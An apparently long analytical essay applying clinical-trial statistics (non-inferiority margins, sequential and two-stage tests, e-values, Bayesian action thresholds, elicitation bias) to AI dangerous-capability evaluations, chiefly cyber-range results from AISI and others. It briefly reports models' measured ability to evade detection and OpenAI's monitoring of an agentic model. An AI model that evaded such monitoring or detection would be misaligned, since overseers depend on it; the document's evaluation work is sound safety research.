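Suppose the level is 30% and the old model succeeded in 10 of 100 attempts. The exact 95% interval is 5% to 18%. An evaluator who followed the FDA's practice of using the cautious end of the interval would set M1 at 30 − 18, or 12 points, and might set M2 at half of that, or 6 points. Showing non-inferiority within 6 points would take about 390 attempts per model if both succeed 10% of the time. If the old model had instead succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, its interval would reach 45%, which is above the 30% level,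 so the evaluator could not set a margin.

The margin should reflect how many attempts an attacker gets. For example, a criminal group might be able to try ten times before defenders stop it. If the group has a 10% chance of at least one success with the old model, and the developer decides that the new model must not raise this above 20%, the success probability per attempt may rise from 1.0% to 2.2%. The margin is then 1.2 points, and the test needs about 1,200 attempts per model. A 10-point margin would allow the group's overall chance of success to rise from 10% to 69%.

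A rough threat model may be enough when the old model is far from the dangerous level. The FDA accepts a similar argument for bacterial pneumonia, for which no placebo-controlled trials of antibiotics exist. In studies from the 1920s to the 1960s, 31% to 82% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of those given antibiotics. The FDA considers a 10-point margin valid because this gap is so large. It would not accept a 15-point margin for a disease with a cure rate of 40% without treatment and 55% with the drug, because a gap that small could come from differences between the studies.

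OpenAI's safety framework sets its limits by describing threats. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Like a non-inferiority test, that wording puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe. But the definition doesn't include a required success rate for the attacks, so an evaluator would have to add one before deriving a margin from it.

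### Small increases that add up

Biocreep is the gradual loss of effectiveness that can occur when each new drug becomes the control for the next. Suppose the first drug lowers the death rate by 12 points and the margin is 4 points. If each successor is almost 4 points worse than the drug before it, the third successor will be barely better than a placebo, even though each was within the margin.

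The same can happen with AI models, and faster. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eleven weeks after the date on its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At that pace, a company would release almost five models a year. If each were 5 percentage points more likely than the last to capture a network, the success probability would rise by more than 20 points in a year, even though every release would be within a 10-point margin of its predecessor.

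Developers who compare their models with a rival's latest release can speed this up. Company A's new model may be within the margin of company B's, and B's next model within the margin of A's. Each company can truthfully say that it added little to what was already available.

The remedy is to compare every new model with the same early model and set one margin for the total increase. In related advice, the FDA suggests that drug companies choose the most effective of several similar drugs as the control. But if the early model was lucky in its attempts, its measured pass rate will be too high, and every later comparison will make the new model look safer than it is. The reference model therefore needs far more attempts than any single successor. Evaluators also have to retest it whenever they replace a range that has become too easy.

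### Attempts that never finished

Some patients in clinical trials move away or stop taking the drug. An intention-to-treat analysis still counts these patients in their assigned groups, while a per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the plan. Intention-to-treat is the cautious choice for showing that a drug is better, because patients who stop taking it shrink the measured difference between the groups. The FDA warns that in a non-inferiority trial, this smaller difference can make an inferior drug pass.

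Software faults shrink the measured difference between AI models in the same way. Suppose a new model would succeed in 45% of attempts and an old one in 30%, but a third of all attempts crash at random. If the evaluator counts crashes as failures, the pass rates fall to 30% and 20%, and the gap falls from 15 points to 10. Excluding crashed attempts restores the gap, as long as attempts that would have succeeded are just as likely to crash as those that would have failed.

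AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range "in every completed run". This is a per-protocol result of 11 out of 11, which excludes a twelfth attempt that was interrupted. An intention-to-treat analysis that counts the interrupted attempt as a failure gives 11 out of 12.

The old model's interrupted attempt affects the estimate of how much more capable GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts, might be. If the evaluator leaves the interrupted attempt out, the upper 95% limit on the increase in success rate is 26 percentage points. Counting it as a failure raises the limit to 35, and counting it as a success lowers it to 24. Counting it as a failure is the cautious choice here because the attempt belongs to the old model. If it had belonged to the new model, counting it as a failure would have made that model look safer.

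A simple rule for a claim of non-inferiority is to count the new model's interrupted attempts as successes and the old model's as failures. The FDA mentions a similar approach for drug trials, which is to fill in missing results as though the new drug were inferior. If the new model still passes, the interruptions don't affect the conclusion. If it doesn't, the evaluator should repeat the interrupted attempts, which is easier than in a drug trial. An attempt that uses up its token budget counts as an ordinary failure because it ran to its planned end.

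### Two published comparisons

Two comparisons from 2026 come close to claims of non-inferiority. In the first, Irregular found that the ability to evade detection was "essentially unchanged" from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, with average success rates of 51% and 52%. At rates near 50%, showing that a new model is within 10 points of an old one takes about 390 independent attempts per model. The averages are consistent with no change, but Irregular doesn't give the number of attempts behind them, so a reader can't tell how large a change they rule out. If each model had 50 attempts, the increase could be as large as 21 points.

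The second comparison is with a model that a rival has already released. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, did about as well on The Last Ones as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A developer could use such a result to argue that publishing the weights adds little to the danger.

AISI's April average for Opus 4.5 with the full token budget comes from only 5 attempts. Opus 4.5 had never completed the range, so the comparison must use the number of steps each model finished. If GLM-5.2 also had 5 attempts, and both models' step counts had a standard deviation of 5, the comparison might not rule out that GLM-5.2 is about 7 of the 32 steps ahead.

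Even 330 attempts per model would leave part of the developer's argument unproved, because a non-inferiority test covers only the outcome the evaluator measured. Two models with the same success probability on a range can still pose different dangers. Anthropic can block users of Opus 4.5 or add safeguards to it, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

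## Stopping early or adding attempts as results come in

Every calculation so far assumes that the evaluator chose the number of attempts before starting and kept to it. An evaluator who sees one model succeed in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10 may want to run ten more with each, and one who sees a model capture a network five times in a row may see no point in a sixth attempt. Both decisions can be sound, but the usual tests and intervals don't account for them.

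### What repeated checking does to false alarms

An evaluator who tests after every batch of attempts, and stops at the first significant result, has several chances of getting a false alarm. With five checks at the 5% level, the total false-alarm rate is far above 5%, though below 25% because later checks reuse the earlier data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates these rates for equally spaced checks, and the stricter level per check that brings the total back to 5%.

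| Number of checks | False alarms when each check uses 5% | Level per check for a 5% total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With 100 checks the false-alarm rate reaches 37%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is certain. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 studies with 100 checks each and got 37.6%. These figures assume normally distributed measurements, but pass-or-fail results behave similarly. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false-alarm rates above 8% with two checks and 11% with four.

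The inflation is smaller in very short series because exact tests are already conservative. Suppose a model's true success probability is 10%, and an evaluator runs an exact binomial test at the 5% level after every attempt to check whether it is higher. The evaluator has a 9% chance of wrongly concluding that it is higher within 20 attempts, compared with 4% for a single test after the twentieth attempt.

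### Running until the first success

Some evaluators want to know only whether a model can do a task at all, so they run it until it succeeds once. Stopping then doesn't weaken the claim that the model can do the task, because one genuine success is enough to show that, however many attempts it took.

The pass rate from such a series is misleading, however. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, one series in ten ends after a single attempt with a pass rate of 100%, and another 9% end after two attempts with a pass rate of 50%. Averaged over all series, the pass rate is

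p/(1 − p) × ln(1/p)

which is 26% when p is 10%. An evaluator who stops at the k-th success, on attempt N, can remove the bias by reporting (k − 1)/(N − 1). If the third success comes on the tenth attempt and ends the test, the unbiased estimate is 2/9, or 22%, and not 30%. The correction is of no use after a single success, because it gives zero unless the model succeeded on its first attempt.

The stopping rule also changes the confidence interval. One success in ten planned attempts gives an exact 95% interval of 0.3% to 45%. If the evaluator instead planned to stop at the first success, and it came on the tenth attempt, the interval is 0.3% to 34%. That test could end only with a success, so the upper limit depends on the nine failures before it. A reader who doesn't know why the evaluator stopped can't tell which interval applies.

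### Wald's test for 10% against 50%

The statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, which lets evaluators check the results after every attempt without inflating the error rates. The test requires two specific hypotheses. Manufacturers used it for quality control in the Second World War, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*.

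Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model captures a network in 10% of attempts or in 50%, and will accept a 5% risk of error either way. A success is 50/10 = 5 times as likely under the 50% hypothesis. A failure is 50/90 = 0.56 times as likely. The evaluator keeps a running score, starting at zero, and adds the natural logarithm of the relevant ratio after each attempt:

success: ln(0.5/0.1) = +1.61

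failure: ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59

The test ends in favour of a 50% success rate when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = +2.94, and in favour of 10% when it falls to −2.94. Two successes at the start bring the score to 3.22 and end the test. Five failures at the start bring it to −2.939, just short of the exact limit of −2.944, so ending the test takes a sixth failure.

The limits control the error rates because any series of results that ends at the upper limit is at least 19 times as likely with a 50% model as with a 10% model. A 50% model ends there at most 100% of the time, so a 10% model ends there at most 1/19 of the time, or 5.3%. The same argument applies to the lower limit. The score usually overshoots a limit when it crosses it, so the actual error rates are lower, at about 3% each.

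A fixed test with both error rates below 5% takes 13 attempts and accepts a 50% success rate if at least four succeed. The next table gives the average number of attempts for Wald's test, calculated from the exact probability of each way it can end.

| True success probability | Average attempts | Chance of deciding for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.6 | 3% |
| 30% | about 12 | 60% |
| 50% | 6.5 | 97% |

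When one of the two hypotheses is true, Wald's test saves a third to a half of the attempts on average. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer attempts on average in that case.

The test saves few attempts when the true success rate lies between the two hypothesized rates. If the true rate is 30%, about one series in twenty runs past 30 attempts. *Trial Sequential Analysis* suggests that medical trials rarely adopted the test because it might never end in such cases. It always ends eventually, but an evaluator with a limited budget needs to cap the number of attempts, and a series that reaches the cap without crossing either limit is inconclusive.

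AISI's counts show that the number of attempts needed varies widely. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all twelve attempts at Zero Energy, so this test would have stopped after two. Mythos Preview succeeded on 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which leaves the score at 0.71, far from both limits. The test would have continued past ten attempts unless an early run of successes had already ended it. But stopping after two successes only decides between success rates of 10% and 50%. The exact interval for 2 of 2 runs from 16% to 100%, so an evaluator who also wants to know how often the model succeeds needs more attempts.

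### Checks planned in advance

Wald's test assumes that each result is known before the next attempt begins. AISI must have run some of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at the same time, so stopping after the second success would have saved little time, and some of the money would already have been spent. Cancer trials have the same difficulty because, as Pocock notes, a tumour can take weeks to respond, and more patients join the trial in the meantime.

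Group-sequential designs suit results that arrive in batches. The evaluator decides in advance how many checks to make and uses a stricter significance level at each than a single test would need. Pocock used the same level at every check, shown in the last column of the first table. He applied five checks to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the third check, tumours had shrunk in 45% of patients on one combination and 47% on the other. At the last, they had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients (34%) and 31 of 59 (53%). The final p-value of 0.04 would be significant in a trial with one test, but it is above the 0.0158 that five checks require. Pocock calls the advantage interesting but inconclusive.

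Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that are very strict early on and relax towards the end. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the difference in terms of z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. With K equally spaced checks, the test stops at check k if

Pocock: z ≥ c

O'Brien–Fleming: z ≥ c × √(K/k)

where c is a constant, different for each method, that keeps the total error at the chosen level. With five checks, O'Brien–Fleming therefore requires a z more than twice as large at the first check as at the last. The last check uses a level close to 5%, so the design costs very little if the test runs to its planned end. One trial of kidney treatment in intensive care, described in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, planned three checks at levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%.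 Allowing for the two extra checks raised the number of patients from 546 to 560.

For two AI models with 20 planned attempts each, an O'Brien–Fleming design with one check halfway uses significance levels of about 0.5% at the check and 4.8% at the end. Under Fisher's test, 7 successes in 10 against none would end the comparison at the halfway point. The newer Mythos checkpoint's 6 in 10 against GPT-5.5's 3 in 10 would not end it, and the evaluator could run the other ten attempts per model without inflating the false-alarm rate. If the evaluator decided to add those ten only after seeing the first results, the false-alarm rate would no longer be controlled.

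### Two stages in ten to thirty attempts

Early cancer trials often test a drug on a few dozen patients to see whether enough tumours respond to justify a larger trial. Many use Richard Simon's 1989 design, which stops after a small first group if the drug looks useless. *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs* (Kim and Schell, 2019) gives an example for distinguishing a response rate of 5% from one of 25%. Researchers treat nine patients and stop if none respond. Otherwise they continue to a total of 17 patients and reject the 5% rate if at least three respond. If the true rate is 5%, the trial uses 12 patients on average.

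Simon's design stops early only for failure. For a dangerous capability, an evaluator has at least as much reason to stop early for success. Mander and Thompson (2010), in *Two-stage designs optimal under the alternative hypothesis*, searched for designs that can do both. The design they found for 5% against 25%, with at most a 10% risk of error in each direction, suits a cyber range well:

| Successes in the first 10 attempts | What the evaluator does |
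|---|---|
| 0 | Stops and decides for 5% |
| 1 | Runs 16 more, and decides for 25% if at least 4 of all 26 succeed |
| 2 or more | Stops and decides for 25% |

The two-stage test averages 13 attempts if the true rate is 25%, ending after the first ten 81% of the time, and 15 attempts if the true rate is 5%. A fixed test with the same error limits takes 20 attempts, though the two-stage test sometimes needs 26. Simon's own version averages 22.9 attempts when the true rate is 25%.

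AISI already makes ten attempts per model on The Last Ones, so it could adopt this plan without changing its routine. The test would have ended with a decision for a 25% success probability for Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded 3 times, and GPT-5.5, which succeeded twice. It would have ended with a decision for 5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten attempts. The decision for 5% is riskier, since a model with a 25% success probability fails all ten attempts 6% of the time. An evaluator who finds that risk too high can make more attempts in the first stage.

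A two-stage design produces a decision, but its observed pass rate can be a biased estimate of the true rate. At a true rate of 25%, the series that stop early for success have an average pass rate of 31%, because only series that happen to get more passes early on stop there. Patra and Jha warn that estimates from any trial stopped early need a correction for this bias.

### E-values as bets against a hypothesis

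Planned checks don't help an evaluator who loses access to a model halfway through, or who receives money for more attempts after the test has ended. E-values, which statisticians have developed mostly since 2019, let the evaluator stop or continue the test for any reason.

An e-value is the money a gambler would have after starting with 1 and betting against a hypothesis at fair odds. For example, the hypothesis might be that a model succeeds in at most 10% of attempts. Odds that are fair at exactly 10% return 10 for every 1 staked on success and 10/9 for every 1 staked on failure. A gambler who suspects that the model succeeds half the time puts half the money on each outcome. A success then multiplies the money by 5 and a failure multiplies it by 5/9, the same ratios as in Wald's test. Here is a run with three failures and three successes.

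| Attempt | Result | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 0.56 |
| 2 | Failure | 0.31 |
| 3 | Success | 1.54 |
| 4 | Failure | 0.86 |
| 5 | Success | 4.29 |
| 6 | Success | 21.4 |

The evaluator rejects the hypothesis once the money reaches 20, which happens here at the sixth attempt. In general, the threshold for an error rate of α is 1/α.

The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. If the hypothesis is true, no bet has a positive expected gain. With a success probability of 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1, and with a lower probability it is less than 1. Now suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20, or after n attempts if that comes first. At each step, the money either stays put or changes by a factor whose expected value is at most 1, so the expected amount at the end is also at most 1. The gambler ends with at least 20 whenever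 the threshold has been reached, and never with less than zero. Therefore

20 × P(money reaches 20 within n attempts) ≤ 1

The probability is at most 1/20, or 5%. This bound holds for every n, so the risk of a false alarm never exceeds 5%, even if the evaluator checks after every attempt forever.

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) points out that this bet is Wald's test without the lower limit. The gambler may also change the stakes between attempts, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results. The evaluator may improve the prompts partway through if the hypothesis is that the model succeeds at most 10% of the time whichever prompt is used.

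After Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts, the money would stand at 5³ × (5/9)⁷ = 2.0, which is weak evidence. The evaluator could report that figure and stop, or add attempts a month later. Four successes in ten new attempts would multiply the money by 18, to 38, which is enough to reject the hypothesis. Another institute could run the new attempts if it used the same test conditions.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimation. The evaluator bets against every possible success probability at once and keeps those against which the money has never reached 20 times its starting amount. With 95% confidence, the range of those kept contains the true probability at every number of attempts simultaneously. One simple way to bet is to spread the initial money evenly over all alternatives from 0% to 100%. After 3 successes in 10 attempts, the range based on the money held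 at that point is 4% to 73%, compared with 7% to 65% for the exact interval. After 12 successes in 12, the lower limit is 63%, compared with 74% for the exact interval.

### The cost of being able to stop at any time

Besides that extra width, the other drawback is a lower chance of detecting a real difference with a given number of attempts. If a model's true success probability is 50%, the bet against 10% reaches 20 within five attempts just over half the time, and within 13 attempts 90% of the time. A fixed test of 13 attempts detects the difference 95% of the time. Matching that power with the bet takes up to 19 attempts.

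The loss is greater for smaller effects. Patra and Jha simulated a modest difference between two groups, 0.2 standard deviations. With 200 people per group, a fixed test detected it 52% of the time and an e-value 21%. The e-value's detection rate reached 92% by 1,000 per group. Its false-alarm rate over 100 checks was about 2%, below the allowed 5%. The unused part of that 5% protects against false alarms if testing continues beyond 1,000 per group, so an evaluator who will never go that far accepts a lower chance of detecting a difference in exchange for protection they don't need.

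Brannath and Fischer show that any adaptive clinical design can be rewritten as a sequence of e-values, and vice versa, so the difference between the two approaches is a matter of choice. Designers of clinical trials try to use up the whole 5% false-positive allowance by the planned end. An evaluator with a firm limit on attempts should do the same, using a design with a known maximum. E-values are better for a test that may resume later or pass to another laboratory.

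### Comparing robots when every trial is slow

Robotics researchers have tested these methods under conditions much like those of a cyber range. Someone has to reset the scene after every trial, so comparisons of two policies (the programs that control a robot) often rest on 10 to 60 trials per policy. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) confirmed that repeated checking inflates errors in this setting too. Running Barnard's test after every trial raised its error rate above the intended 5%.

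Their own method, STEP, requires the researcher to set a maximum number of trials. It divides the 5% evenly over them, so that after half the trials at most 2.5% has been used. Before the first trial, a computer works out which pairs of success counts can trigger a stop at each step without exceeding the allowance, whatever success rate the two policies share. The researcher then only needs to look up the current counts.

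Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with a method based on e-values and with one based on a normal approximation.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy | Trials needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 17 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 7 to 14 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 59% and 68% | 100 | undecided |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 to 417 |

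The ranges cover all three methods and, in the first two rows, different maximum numbers of trials. The second and third rows compare one policy under two sets of conditions. Raising the maximum from 50 trials to 500 delayed STEP's decision only from 19 trials to 23 on the towel task and from 8 to 13 on the spill task. A high maximum therefore adds few trials when the gap is large. On the cubes task, STEP needed 225 trials, the e-value method 329 and the normal approximation 417.

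The carrot result is more sobering for evaluators of AI models. A 9-point gap was still undecided after 100 trials each, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that settling it would take a maximum of about 500. Sequential testing greatly shortens easy comparisons, but close ones still need many trials.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to ranking several policies. It gives more trials to the policies whose comparisons it can currently settle most efficiently. When it settles a comparison, it passes that comparison's share of the permitted error to the others. On four policies from a public robotics benchmark, it needed about half as many trials as a method using the Bonferroni correction. The benchmark's own leaderboard, which scores policies by people's preferences between pairs, always gives a complete order, but that order changed between 2,450 and 5,106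 trials. At 5,106 trials, *AnyRank* separated the two weakest of seven policies from the rest but left the top five unranked.

### Choosing the tasks as results come in

Evaluators who look for weaknesses adapt the number of attempts and also choose each test case based on the last one. For example, a tester who finds a promising attack tries variations on it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what this kind of search can prove with the 10 to 50 cases practitioners typically use. Such a search can't estimate average performance, because the auditor deliberately seeks out hard cases.

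Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as a group of inputs, making up at least a set share of all inputs, on which the system's accuracy falls below a threshold. They then test two hypotheses with separate bets:

- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it shows that the system has one.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's search will have found a failure mode by the time a set number of cases is used up, and will keep sampling from failing groups. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

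Each wrong answer raises the value of the bet against the model's hypothesis. The audit ends when either that bet or the one against the auditor's hypothesis reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false verdict is at most 5%, however the auditor picks the cases. The bet against the auditor's hypothesis can't begin until the set number of cases is used up, because Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test could usefully reject that hypothesis sooner.

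One test of the method used science questions and a simulated system deliberately made worse at chemistry. An adaptive automated auditor, which learned from each answer, found the fault far more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans. An auditor told in advance where the fault lay could prove it with 15 to 25 cases. Another test used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its accuracy, judged against human readers, was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told what the categories were.

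For a dangerous capability, an evaluator could reverse the scoring, so that a failure mode is a kind of target on which the model succeeds too often. The savings would then depend on how well the evaluator searches. In the experiments, the auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a fault. Those verdicts were statistically valid, because a pass means only that the auditor's search did not settle on a failing group. A pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists.

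## Which mistake costs more, and which errors extra attempts do not reduce

The tests described so far limit false alarms to 5% or 2.5%, conventions that nobody chose with dangerous AI models in mind. If treating a dangerous model as harmless (a miss) is far worse than treating a harmless model as dangerous (a false alarm), evidence too weak to be statistically significant may still justify precautions. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether such evidence is enough.

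### The case for waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect statements from people who want strong evidence first. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". The investor Martin Casado wants new rules only once people understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Applied to a result such as 6 of 10 against 3 of 10, the argument runs roughly like this:

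1. Restricting a model has real costs, including slower work for the defenders who would have used it.
2. A short series of attempts often suggests a difference that a longer one would not confirm.
3. Nobody can put a meaningful probability on a catastrophe without precedent, so nobody can show that the expected harm exceeds the costs.
4. Policymakers should therefore wait for strong evidence before restricting the model.

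The first premise is true of a ban but much less so of a duty to register a model or report test results. Casper and colleagues call bans substantive rules and such duties process rules. They accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence.

The second premise is correct, but short series of trials also miss real differences. The third comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who were writing about artificial general intelligence. It is weaker when applied to break-ins to company networks, which have happened many times. Releasing a model without extra safeguards also relies on a judgement that the danger is unlikely, even if nobody writes the probability down.

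### The case against waiting

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. A miss costs far more than a false alarm, because a developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard but can't undo an attack.
2. A significance test limits only false alarms. With ten attempts per model, it usually misses even a difference as large as 60% against 30%.
3. Better evidence may arrive too late, because the companies that hold much of it can gain from delay.
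4. Waiting for significance therefore usually means making the more expensive mistake.

In support of the third premise, Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. That history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that every such request is wrong. They also cite the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, by the same formula that gives the upper limit after no successes.

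The first premise is the most open to dispute, because the only harm that counts against a miss is the harm the precaution would have prevented. If attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, restricting this one prevents little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers measure the risk a model adds against different baselines, so they can reach different conclusions about similar models.

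The US Supreme Court considered a related question in 2011, in a case about the drug company Matrixx, which had not told investors about reports of adverse reactions to one of its products. According to the law firm Jones Day (2011), Matrixx wanted a "bright line" rule under which such reports could matter to investors only once they were statistically significant. The court unanimously rejected that rule (SCOTUSblog, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*). The case concerned disclosure, which is less of a burden than withdrawing a drug, so the ruling supports a low standard of evidence for reporting a danger more than for banning a product.

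### A threshold for acting

Both sides could accept the same decision rule and disagree about what to put into it. Let P be the probability that the model is dangerous. Taking precautions has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_false alarm, and not taking them has an expected cost of P × C_miss. Precautions are the cheaper choice when

P > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about 1%.

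Doctors know this as the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer described in 1975. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy, because it is toxic.

By the same reasoning, different precautions against the same model can have different thresholds. Constantin reports that after GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. If the alarm had been false, they would have done some unnecessary work. Justifying a ban on the model would have required a higher probability of danger.

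OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a response between those two. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, it continued developing the model but paused any internal work with it that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training.

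The rule's weak point is its assumption about how bad each mistake is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes that most companies set thresholds for a model's capabilities rather than for the likelihood and severity of harm. Without an estimate of the harm, the ratio of ten to one is a guess. But people who insist on statistical significance also assume a ratio, and an odd one. In a large sample, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 97.5% that the leading model is better, if the analyst had no view beforehand. Requiring that much certainty makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss.

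### The probability that one model is better

The decision rule requires a probability of danger, which a Bayesian calculation can provide but a p-value cannot. With a uniform prior, the newer Mythos checkpoint's 6 successes in 10 attempts give the distribution Beta(7, 5) for its success probability, and GPT-5.5's 3 in 10 give Beta(4, 8). There is a 90% chance that a random draw from the first distribution exceeds one from the second, and this is the probability that the Mythos checkpoint has the higher success rate.

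The next table repeats the calculation with other priors. It shows the probability that the first model in each pair truly succeeds more often.

| Prior | 3 of 10 against 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform for each model | 68% | 90% |
| The two models' rates are related | 64% | 84% |
| 50% chance of no difference, otherwise uniform | 23% | 48% |

The 90% is compatible with the p-value of 0.37 for the same counts, because a p-value is not the probability that the models are equal.

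All of these probabilities are far above 9%, but they don't yet justify precaution. With uniform priors, the probability that the first model is better is 50% before anyone runs any attempts, and "better" includes increases too small to matter. The decision rule should use the probability of an increase large enough to be dangerous, such as 20 percentage points.

| Evidence | Chance of a 20-point increase, uniform priors | With a 50% chance of no difference |
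|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 32% | 16% |
| 3 of 10 against 2 of 10 | 26% | 8.5% |
| 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 | 61% | 33% |

If a miss is ten times worse than a false alarm, a result of 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 justifies precautions under both the uniform and the sceptical prior, even though the difference is far from statistically significant. A result of 3 of 10 against 2 of 10 justifies them only under the uniform prior, because under the sceptical prior the chance of a dangerous increase is just below the threshold.

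Neither prior is obviously right. Giving "no difference" a 50% chance is hard to defend for a new version of a model, since developers usually expect a version they release to be better than the last. The uniform prior makes large differences too likely for models that may be closely related. A developer who objects to it can run more attempts. If each model succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, the chance of a 20-point increase would be about 7% even with uniform priors.

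The choice of prior matters even more when both models always succeed or always fail. Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, compare the uniform prior with one in which a low rate for one group makes a low rate for the other more likely (the second row of the first table above). If two groups both succeed in 100 of 100 trials, the data favour equality over a difference by a factor of 51 under the uniform prior, but only 1.4 under the other, which they recommend as the default. An evaluator who follows their advice should be slow to conclude from two perfect records that the models are equally capable.

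### Errors that every attempt repeats

These probabilities assume that the attempts measure the success rate that matters. If a test gives a model too few tokens or poor tools, every attempt understates what the model can do. The average size of such an error is the bias, b. Together with sampling variation, it determines the expected squared error of a pass rate:

total error² = b² + p(1 − p)/n

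Here p is the success probability under the conditions of the test. Running more attempts shrinks only the second term.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which would be an elicitation shortfall of 25 percentage points. If a model succeeds 30% of the time in the test but would succeed 50% of the time with a larger budget and better tools, the result is biased downward by 20 points.

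| Attempts | Sampling error (standard deviation) | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.5 points | 20 points | 28.6 points |
| 6 | 18.7 | 20 | 27.4 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 20 | 24.7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 20 | 20.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 20 | 20.1 |

The two sources of error are equal when n = p(1 − p)/b². For a shortfall of 20 points, that is 0.21/0.04, or 5.25 attempts, so the shortfall is the larger source of error from the sixth attempt on. They are equal at 21 attempts if the shortfall is 10 points, and at 84 if it is 5 points.

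More attempts can make the result more misleading. Three successes in ten attempts give an exact interval of 7% to 65%, which includes the 50% that the model could achieve with the larger budget and better tools, but thirty in a hundred give 21% to 40%, which excludes it. Seven attempts with that budget and those tools would have a typical error of 19 points, which is smaller than the 20-point error that any number of attempts without them would leave.

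Results on The Last Ones show how far a small token budget can understate a model's capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a budget of 10 million, an evaluator could have recorded 299 failures in a row for Mythos Preview and put its success probability below 1%, yet the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million. Even that result is probably too low for a better-funded attacker, because AISI found that the model's progress was still rising at the 100 million limit.

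Comparing two models doesn't remove the bias unless both have the same shortfall, and AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A small, fixed budget can therefore make a new model look no more dangerous than an old one, and running more attempts would only make that false conclusion seem more certain. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

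Setup errors can bias a result in the other direction. In every attempt on Zero Energy, the misconfigured router gave the agents more access than AISI intended, so running a hundred more attempts would not have removed the advantage. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test an attacker outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold.

AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' abilities, since better tools or a larger budget might reveal more. But 12 of 12 is not a minimum success rate against real companies, because the accidental access, the disabled safeguards and the absence of human defenders all made success more likely than it would be for an attacker using the public version of the model against a well-defended company.

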